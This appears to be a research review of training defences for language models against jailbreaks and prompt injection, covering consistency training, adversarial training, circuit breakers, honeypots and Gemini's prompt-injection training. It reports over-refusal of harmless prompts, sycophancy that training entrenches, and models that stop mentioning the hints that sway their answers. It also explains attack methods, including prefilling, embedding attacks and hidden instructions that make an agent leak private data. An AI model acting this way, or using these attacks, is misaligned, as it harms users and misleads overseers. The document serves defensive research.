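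A possible reason is that output consistency trains the model on a whole chain of cautious reasoning, so the refusal may come to depend on that reasoning, while activation consistency acts on the last few tokens before the reasoning begins. To test this, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with text from the undefended model that argued for answering. Models trained with output consistency often followed the inserted reasoning and answered, while those trained with activation consistency usually still refused.

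They also applied both methods to prompt injection, where the added text is the hidden instruction. An attack succeeded if any of eight attempts made the model start its reply with a word the attacker had chosen. On gpt-oss-20b, output consistency was better than activation consistency against fixed attacks but worse against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded on 57.4% of test cases against output consistency and 37.0% against activation consistency. Neither method made a small Gemma 4 model robust. The tests covered only single replies, so they don't show how well either method would protect a model that browses the web or handles email.

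Han and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models against an adaptive attacker. It succeeded on 12% and 4% of requests when the models were trained with ordinary output consistency, and on 0% and 1% when they were trained with renewed responses. The paper's abstract reports a wider gap that doesn't match these figures, with 87% of attacks stopped under ordinary output consistency and 99% with renewed responses.

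### Consistent but wrong

Consistency training assumes that the response to the plain prompt is good. If it isn't, the model learns to repeat the mistake more reliably. Irpan and colleagues removed such cases from their jailbreak data, but this is only possible when someone can tell which responses are bad.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested consistency training on open-weight models that had deliberately been given various faults. In already sycophantic models, activation consistency raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output consistency raised it by an average of 10 points, but the results varied too much to rule out chance. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because these models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts. Both methods sharply reduced a different fault, exploiting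 flaws in how a task is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear erratically and strengthens stable ones. They recommend dealing with sycophancy before applying it.

A model can also meet a consistency goal in an unhelpful way. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method for training a model to treat opposing political requests alike. Rewarding only equal tone pushed the model towards hedging and refusing both sides, while rewarding only equal helpfulness pushed it towards uncritical agreement with both, so the researchers had to combine the two rewards.

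### Ignoring too much

The added text may also be useful evidence. If a user who suggests an answer is usually right, a good model would give the suggestion some weight. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) trained two small models with four consistency methods and tested them on questions they got wrong without a hint. Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The training data was partly responsible, because in 144 of the 239 cases where the hint was right, the response that Gemma 2 2B learned to copy disagreed with it. Using the correct answers to choose better training responses mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of hint.

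The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues tested hints at the end of the prompt, activation consistency removed less than a tenth of their harmful influence. Varying the hints' position during training made output consistency more effective against hints at the end, but on Llama 3.1 8B it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

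Output consistency can also make it harder to notice, from reading a model's reasoning, that a hint influenced its answer. The plain prompt contains no hint, so the response that the model learns to copy never mentions one. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained this way mentioned the hint much less often, even on questions where the hint still changed their answers.

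Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final answers. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer in 40% of its responses with the hint and 5% without it. Each response to the prompt with the hint earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_0)(T - p)$$

where $p$ is 0.40, $p_0$ is 0.05, and $T$ is 1 if the response picks the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. Following the hint earns −0.21 and not following it earns +0.14, whatever the reasoning mentions. On kinds of hint absent from training, this reduced sycophancy at least as much as output consistency did, and the models mostly kept mentioning the hints. It needed only 64 training questions, but 256 responses to each. Gupta and colleagues found that rate matching also taught Gemma 2 2B to answer D on 54% of questions without a hint, which made it look more resistant to hints for other letters than it was.

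Developers still have to choose the added text in advance, whereas adversarial training searches for the text that does the most damage. Training on one kind of text can also do harm elsewhere. Gautam and colleagues used output consistency to stop Gemma 3 27B from writing distressed-sounding replies when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. It worked, but the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure. Training on jailbreaks had a useful side effect, more than halving the influence of users' wrong suggestions.

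## Adversarial training

Instead of using fixed misleading text, as consistency training does, adversarial training uses a program to search for changes that make the current model fail. The program trains the model to behave well despite those changes, then searches again because the updated model has different weaknesses. The method began with image classifiers, and researchers have adapted it to chat models mainly to defend against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

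### The inner and outer steps

The training data consists of harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful reply $y_{\text{harm}}$ and a refusal $y_{\text{safe}}$. The inner step looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x + \delta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The outer step holds $\delta^*$ fixed and updates the weights to reduce

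$$\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}} - \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}}\big] - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big]}_{\text{retain}}$$

The "away" term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the "toward" term makes the refusal more likely. The retain term uses ordinary requests $u$ with good replies $v$. Without it, the model could do well by refusing everything.

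Suppose a model gives the harmful reply to the plain request 1% of the time. The inner step might find a change that raises this to 60%, and the outer step then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The next inner step has to find a different one. Schwinn and colleagues point out that finding the true worst case is computationally intractable in most practical settings, so the inner step is an approximate search.

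A chat model has no single correct label to attack, so developers search for inputs that make it give one particular harmful reply. They hope that training the model to refuse those inputs will also make it refuse to give other harmful replies.

### Searching over words or embeddings

Methods differ mainly in where they apply the perturbation. R2D2, which the HarmBench team published with its benchmark, searched for tokens to add to the request. Because text can't be changed in tiny steps, the program had to try many candidates. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial input.

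Xhonneux and colleagues' alternative, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the request's embeddings, which are numbers that vary smoothly, as pixel values do. A program can therefore calculate which small change most raises the chance of the harmful reply. Ten such steps took 20 passes through the model. One update of the model took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, although R2D2 handled four times as many examples per update. They estimate that R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation as CAT over a whole training run.

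CAT trains models on perturbed embeddings, which usually match no real word, but it also made text attacks considerably less successful on average across five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Attacks in which another model rewrote the request still often worked on two of the five. Fine-tuning one of the models with a variant of CAT but without the perturbations did not improve robustness.

Across several versions of that model, resistance to embedding attacks also correlated with resistance to word-level search at 0.99. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with only about four data points, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

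After R2D2 training, the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse commands. It also answered harmful requests that were worded politely. Standard tests of usefulness missed the problem because they left out the markers that normally surround a user's message, and the model was much less cautious without them.

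It is less clear which method is more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 40% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT when another model rewrote the harmful requests. *MixAT* (2025) tested publicly released versions of both with the same kind of attack and found the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Each group used only 40 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The results probably depend on details of how each group ran the attack.

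### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the change deeper inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns the activations into a reply. The inner step becomes

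$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big[g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\; y_{\text{harm}}\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the harmful reply, so a low value means that the model is likely to produce it. In practice they perturbed four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own limit. They changed only the activations for the prompt, not those for the reply.

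The argument for perturbing activations during training is that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it. Activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing them may reactivate the suppressed ability directly, regardless of the wording an attacker would need. The training can then act on the ability itself.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent adversarial training (LAT) with embedding perturbations and compared the result with plain refusal training on Llama-3-8B, averaging three training runs. The attack success rate for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply, was 48.8% before training, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after adversarial training. For word-level search, the rate was 19.7% before training, 3.9% after refusal training and 0.9% after adversarial training. Accuracy on MMLU dropped from 63.8%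 to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and did at least as well on all but one measure.

The trained Llama-3 model still answered 99.8% of the harmless requests in the researchers' own test. But *MixAT* reports that the released model answered only 63.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 98.0% for the original model. *MixAT* also reports that retraining with the public code did not reproduce the released model's robustness. At least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of harmful requests to the retrained version, compared with 40% for the released one.

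### Words and embeddings together

MixAT, the method that gives *MixAT* its name, starts from a reworded request and then perturbs its embeddings. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of persuasive rewordings of a request, the allowed inputs are

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

CAT searches only near the original wording, while MixAT searches near many wordings. Half of MixAT's training batches used rewordings and the other half used plain requests, because models trained on too few plain harmful requests became worse at refusing them.

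The table compares both methods on 40 harmful requests. The attack on a request counts as successful if at least one of seven kinds of attack got a reply that a judge model rated harmful. The last three columns show the share of harmless XSTest prompts the models answered. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Any-attack success, no defence | CAT | MixAT | XSTest answered, no defence | CAT | MixAT |
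|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

All four models were far more robust with MixAT, but three of them then refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended replies, fell from 73.3 to 55.6 for Llama-3-8B and from 85.3 to 62.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, changed by about two points at most, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores would have missed these declines.

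Training on rewordings and embedding perturbations separately, rather than together, raised the any-attack rate from 12.5% to 22.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 37.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The table gives 15% rather than 12.5% for Zephyr-7B, a difference of one request.) Generating all the adversarial examples from the original model at the start, rather than repeating the search during training, raised the rate further, to 25% on Zephyr-7B and 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. This second result is good evidence that the min-max loop works better than plain augmentation with old attacks.

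The estimated training cost was about $11 for Zephyr-7B and $53 for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with $192 for training a 7-billion-parameter model with R2D2. When 10% of the examples were word-level attacks, the any-attack rate on Zephyr-7B fell further, to 7.5%, but the cost rose to about $80.

A model that rarely gives a harmful reply on a single attempt can still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. The researchers sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt from the trained Llama-3-8B. As they made the sampling more random, the average share of harmful replies barely changed, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten rose.

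### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also change activations, but without an inner search. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that the harmful replies attacks aim for are a more limited set than the attacks themselves, which a developer can't list in full. They train the model to disrupt the activations that lead to such replies, whatever the prompt.

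The method uses two data sets. On the harmful texts $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_\theta(x_s),\, h_{\theta_0}(x_s))\big)$$

where $h_{\theta_0}$ is the original model's list of activations and $h_\theta$ that of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the activations until they have nothing in common with the ones that produced harmful text. On ordinary texts $x_r$, a retain loss keeps the activations close to the original:

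$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\|_2$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting objective and ends with equal weight on both objectives. When a trained model begins a harmful reply, it tends to break off or produce incoherent text.

Llama-3-8B already refused most harmful requests, so those requests would not have produced the activations that the researchers wanted to disrupt, and they trained on the harmful replies alone. Averaged over ten conditions, most of them attacks, the success rate on this model fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and its MT-Bench score hardly changed (8.05 to 8.00). On Mistral-7B the average was 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2.

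Zou and colleagues reported that one of the attacks, which changed the model's embeddings directly, succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to that attack and raised its success rate against circuit-breaker models to 100%. The result matters most for open-weight models, because users of a commercial chat service can't alter embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler warn that it may not carry over to text attacks, but it does refute the stronger claim that the model had lost the ability to produce the harmful output.

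### Why embedding perturbations help against text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation of why CAT works. A real chat model is too complicated for such a proof, so they studied a transformer (the type of network behind chat models) with its non-linear parts removed. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved question, and the model has to infer the rule from the examples.

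During training, an adversary perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$ each. At test time, the attacker changes the last $k$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each, as a stand-in for adversarial text near the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the robust risk $R$ after training satisfies

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + k\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

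Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. $O$ omits constant factors. The limit on the risk rises with the strength of the attack and falls with the size of the training perturbation. Roughly, any change to the input also changes the embedding, so a model that is robust to all embedding changes up to some size is also robust to the input changes that cause them.

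The proof establishes less than this suggests. Lowering the limit on the risk doesn't necessarily lower the risk itself, and the second term doesn't shrink however large $\epsilon$ becomes. The proof also uses an upper bound on the real training objective, because the real one was too hard to solve. The simplified model only predicts numbers, so nothing in it corresponds to refusing a request.

The formula predicts that robustness should improve if the embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty for uneven singular values to CAT and tested the new version, ER-CAT, on six models. They measured usefulness as the percentage of instructions for which a judge model chose the tested model's answer over one from an old OpenAI model, corrected for length.

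| Model | Before training | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

On Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, ER-CAT was much more useful than CAT and usually a little less robust. On Llama-2-7B, it was a little less useful but clearly more robust, and the success rate of word-level search fell from 23.6% to 15.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lost a lot of usefulness without a consistent gain in robustness.

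This is weak support for the theory. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a fifth of the weight that CAT gave it, which could explain the better usefulness on two models even if the singular values had no effect. Changing the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect in either of the two models where Fu and Wang tried this. The table is more informative about CAT itself, which took only 13 to 16 minutes to train on the larger models but seriously damaged most of them.

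### Poor search and poor coverage

A model can resist an elaborate computer-generated attack and still answer the same harmful request when it is phrased in another language or in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) explains this by separating two sources of error. The first is poor search, when the inner step of training misses the most damaging perturbation of a training prompt. The second is poor coverage, when the training prompts don't represent the many natural ways of making the same request.

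What a developer wants to reduce is the robust risk over all natural prompts that could lead to harmful replies:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the true distribution of such prompts $x$ and replies $y$. What training actually reduces is the same quantity averaged over a fixed data set, often of only a few hundred requests. A better search lowers the loss around those requests. It does little for a past-tense version that lies far from all of them.

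Distributional adversarial training (DAT) replaces the fixed set with generated prompts. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, so it is good at producing a reply to a prompt but not a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so it can hold a harmful reply fixed and generate varied prompts that might have led to it. DAT then applies CAT's embedding perturbations to those prompts:

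$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y,\, y_{\text{safe}})\Big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful replies, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ combines the away and toward terms. The retain term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts.

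For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to defend, and kept the 16 that worked best. This left 1,600 training prompts.

#### The bound and its assumption

How well DAT should work depends on how closely the generated prompts resemble natural ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts for a given reply. (It is unrelated to the perturbation limit $\epsilon$.) This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

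$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the robust risk on generated prompts. The proof is short. For any one reply, the two risks average the same loss over different prompts. Moving from one distribution to the other can change the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times their distance. Averaging over replies gives the result.

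With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true risk is within 0.2 of the risk on generated prompts. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the bound is 1.8, which is nearly useless because the two risks can never differ by more than 2. Hu and colleagues did not measure $\varepsilon$, which would be hard because nobody has the true distribution of natural prompts. They also kept only the 16 most effective prompts in 1,000, so the model trained on a different distribution from the one in the theorem. The bound is a reason to improve the prompt generator, but it gives no guarantee for the trained models.

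#### What the experiments found

The tests used 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts got a reply that a judge model scored as harmful. Some attacks made about 1,000 attempts per behaviour, so the rates are much higher than they would be for single attempts. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B. The any-attack column also counts repeated sampling of the plain request.

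| Training | Word-level search | Rewriting by a model | Random changes to the text | Generated natural prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with word-level attacks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
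| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Against models trained with the earlier methods, word-level search succeeded on only 3% to 9% of behaviours, but attacks using generated natural prompts succeeded on 77% to 94%. With DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours, compared with 77% for the next best method. Because the test used only 100 behaviours, the plausible ranges are wide, roughly 27% to 46% and 68% to 84%, but they don't overlap. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-14B, at 18% against 75%.

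The second-last row supports the division into two kinds of error. Training on generated prompts without embedding perturbations did best on natural prompts (23%), but the model still failed on 88% of behaviours under random changes to the text. CAT handled random changes better but did poorly on natural prompts. Only the combination of the two methods did reasonably well on both.

Coverage also improved with more data. In a separate set of runs, training on 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of 1 cut the success rate of natural prompts from 54% to 22%, with little change in over-refusal. The choice of prompts mattered too. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, natural prompts succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt.

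The study's main weakness is that the natural prompts in the test came from the same diffusion generator as those in training. DAT was trained on this kind of prompt and the other methods were not, so the comparison favours it. The paper opens with past-tense and translated requests as examples of the problem, but the experiments include neither. They show that DAT's robustness extends to new harmful behaviours, but do not establish whether it extends to natural wordings that the generator would not produce. Encouragingly, the generated prompts worked on several other models far more often than word-level attacks did, so they probably exploit weaknesses that are not specific to one model.

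DAT did not reduce over-refusal. The share of XSTest requests answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same drop as under CAT. (*MixAT* reports 98% for an undefended Llama-3-8B, so the two groups evidently scored the test differently, and their figures aren't comparable.) Circuit breakers appear to do much better on XSTest, but their training data included it. When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings, DAT resisted natural prompts better than CAT or MixAT at any given level of over-refusal. Both models in the study were small by current standards. The next section covers how adversarial training changes with model size.

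### Honeypots

All of these methods treat every harmful reply as equally bad. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, try to control what happens when a defence fails. Their honeypots are replies that sound harmful but contain nothing an attacker could use. Training still pushes the model away from honeypots, but less strongly than from genuinely harmful replies. The extra loss is

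$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_{\text{honey}}) - s_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}) - m\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $s_\theta(y)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in a reply, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $m$ is the margin by which the honeypot should be more likely, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. If an attack does get past the refusal, the model should then be more likely to produce the useless reply.

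Simko and colleagues added this loss to circuit breakers and to a simpler "threshold" defence, which trains the model until harmful replies fall below a set probability. They then tested the models against an attacker that learned from its successes and failures. The table gives the average score from four judge models and the percentage of replies that the strictest judge rated as practically useful to an attacker.

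| Model and defence | Average harm score | With honeypots | Useful to an attacker | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, threshold | 78.6 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 47.4 | 54.6 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, threshold | 74.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, circuit breakers | 72.8 | 55.1 | 44.4 | 8.3 |

Across both sets of tests, the second of which used embedding attacks, honeypots lowered the average score in seven of eight settings, by about 12 points overall. The exception was circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, where honeypots made the adaptive attacker more successful on both measures. The researchers had used embedding attacks to choose the strength of the new loss. The strongest setting did best against those attacks but apparently worked poorly against the adaptive attacker. Accuracy on ordinary tests fell by at most about 1.5 points.

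The judge of practical usefulness was instructed to treat honeypots as useless, which favours the method, so human ratings are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 4, people's average usefulness rating for replies to attacks on Qwen-3-8B fell from 2.43 to 1.71 for the threshold defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 for circuit breakers.

Honeypots also make other defences harder to measure. Several common judge models flagged over 90% of the honeypot training replies as harmful, almost the same rate as real harmful replies. A defence that made every successful attack useless could therefore still have a high attack success rate under those judges.

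### Training Gemini against prompt injection

Adversarial training is also used in industry, where, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), it is common to run an automated attacker against a model and then train the model on the injections that worked. The most detailed public account is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in material such as emails.

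Adversarial training against prompt injection can teach the model to be both secure and useful with each example, because the right response is to finish the user's task and ignore the hidden instruction. This is an advantage over training against jailbreaks.

To build its training data, the team first created varied conversations in which Gemini used tools, such as one that retrieves email, and had access to invented private information. Automated attackers then produced many thousands of hidden instructions that made the model try to send that information to someone else. To get a good response to each successful attack, the team gave the model an added warning not to reveal private information, and kept only the responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. The team then trained Gemini on these examples without the warning, followed by further reinforcement learning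 on attacks.

The table compares Gemini 2.0, which did not have this training, with Gemini 2.5. Each attack adapted to its target model and succeeded if the model called a tool with the private information in the correct form. The figures are the percentages of new conversations in which the best hidden instruction worked. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
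|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (plain language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic (plain language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 47 percentage points. The defence nearly eliminated attacks that used random-looking text, even with the unfamiliar tool, but one plain-language attack still worked almost every time on the calendar. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in plain language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

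In a static test of 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Combining the training with the warning gave the best protection. Adding the warning cut the calendar attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning alone had reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it accounted for most of the protection in this case. Unlike the training, the warning may also stop the model from passing private information to someone the user trusts, even when the user wants it to.

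Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. This is a much better result than the small research models achieved. This may be partly because the adversarial examples were a small addition to a full training programme, with responses close to what the model would have written anyway. A leaderboard score is also too coarse to rule out smaller losses, such as a tendency to ignore instructions in a document even when the user wants the model to follow them.

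The team trained Gemini on the same attack methods it used for testing. It acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the training protects against other methods, and describes adversarial training as necessary but not sufficient. Later work has tried to widen the range of attacks. Several earlier defences had trained models on hidden instructions written by hand or from templates. *PIPETTE* uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that can write new hidden instructions for many tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) first trains an attacker with access only to the model's visible behaviour, then trains the defender against the injections the attacker found. In both cases, the defender can learn only from attacks that the trained attacker finds.

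## Larger models and longer reasoning

Developers are training larger models and letting them reason for longer before answering, for reasons unrelated to attackers. If either change also made models robust, developers would have less need for dedicated defences such as adversarial training.

### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested how size affects robustness in two families of open-weight models. The ten Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so size is nearly the only difference between them. The researchers also tested models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

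They turned most of the models into classifiers, because a classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong and even tiny models can do simple classification. The six tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review is positive, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. Each attack added a few tokens to the input and succeeded if the model then gave a wrong answer on an example it had previously got right.

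Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, word-level search succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and on choosing the more harmless conversation, but not on spam.

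Howe and colleagues also tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Here robustness rose steadily with model size. They attribute this to the chat models' safety training, since their other experiments suggest that larger models learn more from each training example.

A later result also suggests that size alone is a poor guide. The largest of the seven models that Niloy and Rahaman tested ranked third on their judge model's main measure.

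The success rates that Howe and colleagues measured are out of date, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 are old models that nobody would deploy today without further safety training. The trends may still hold, but the study tested only models far smaller than current commercial ones.

### Attack compute and defence compute

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 new adversarial examples, then trained it on a mix of 1,000 adversarial and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

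Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round used so much more computation that they needed more in total. They also handled one kind of unfamiliar attack better. All the training attacks came at the end of the input. When the researchers moved the attack to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

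Attackers benefit from computation too. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, task and attack. When success is rare, this means that $\rho$ is roughly proportional to $\kappa^a$. If $a$ is 0.5, for example, an attacker who spends four times as much can raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%. In most of the combinations tested, $a$ was smaller for larger models.

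The researchers measured how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute forced the attacker to use more, but less than twice as much. The attacker therefore has the advantage if both sides keep doubling their compute. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. This prediction is extrapolated from small classifiers, and it may underestimate the defender because the word-level search used in training is much less efficient than the embedding perturbations of continuous adversarial training.

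The comparison also leaves out reuse. A developer pays for training once, and that training protects every copy of the model, whereas the attack costs are for a single input. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it repeatedly.

### Deliberative alignment

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to teach safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them. Ordinary refusal training instead gives the model examples, from which it must infer the rules. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series, which began with o1.

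Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe the steps in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. The developer starts with harmful and harmless prompts, each labelled with a safety category such as privacy or self-harm. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the written rules for its category, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards poor examples.

The developer then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the shortened prompts, reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules itself. Each request then takes less compute than it would with a long rulebook in the prompt, and this avoids the risk that the model overlooks a rule in the middle of the rulebook.

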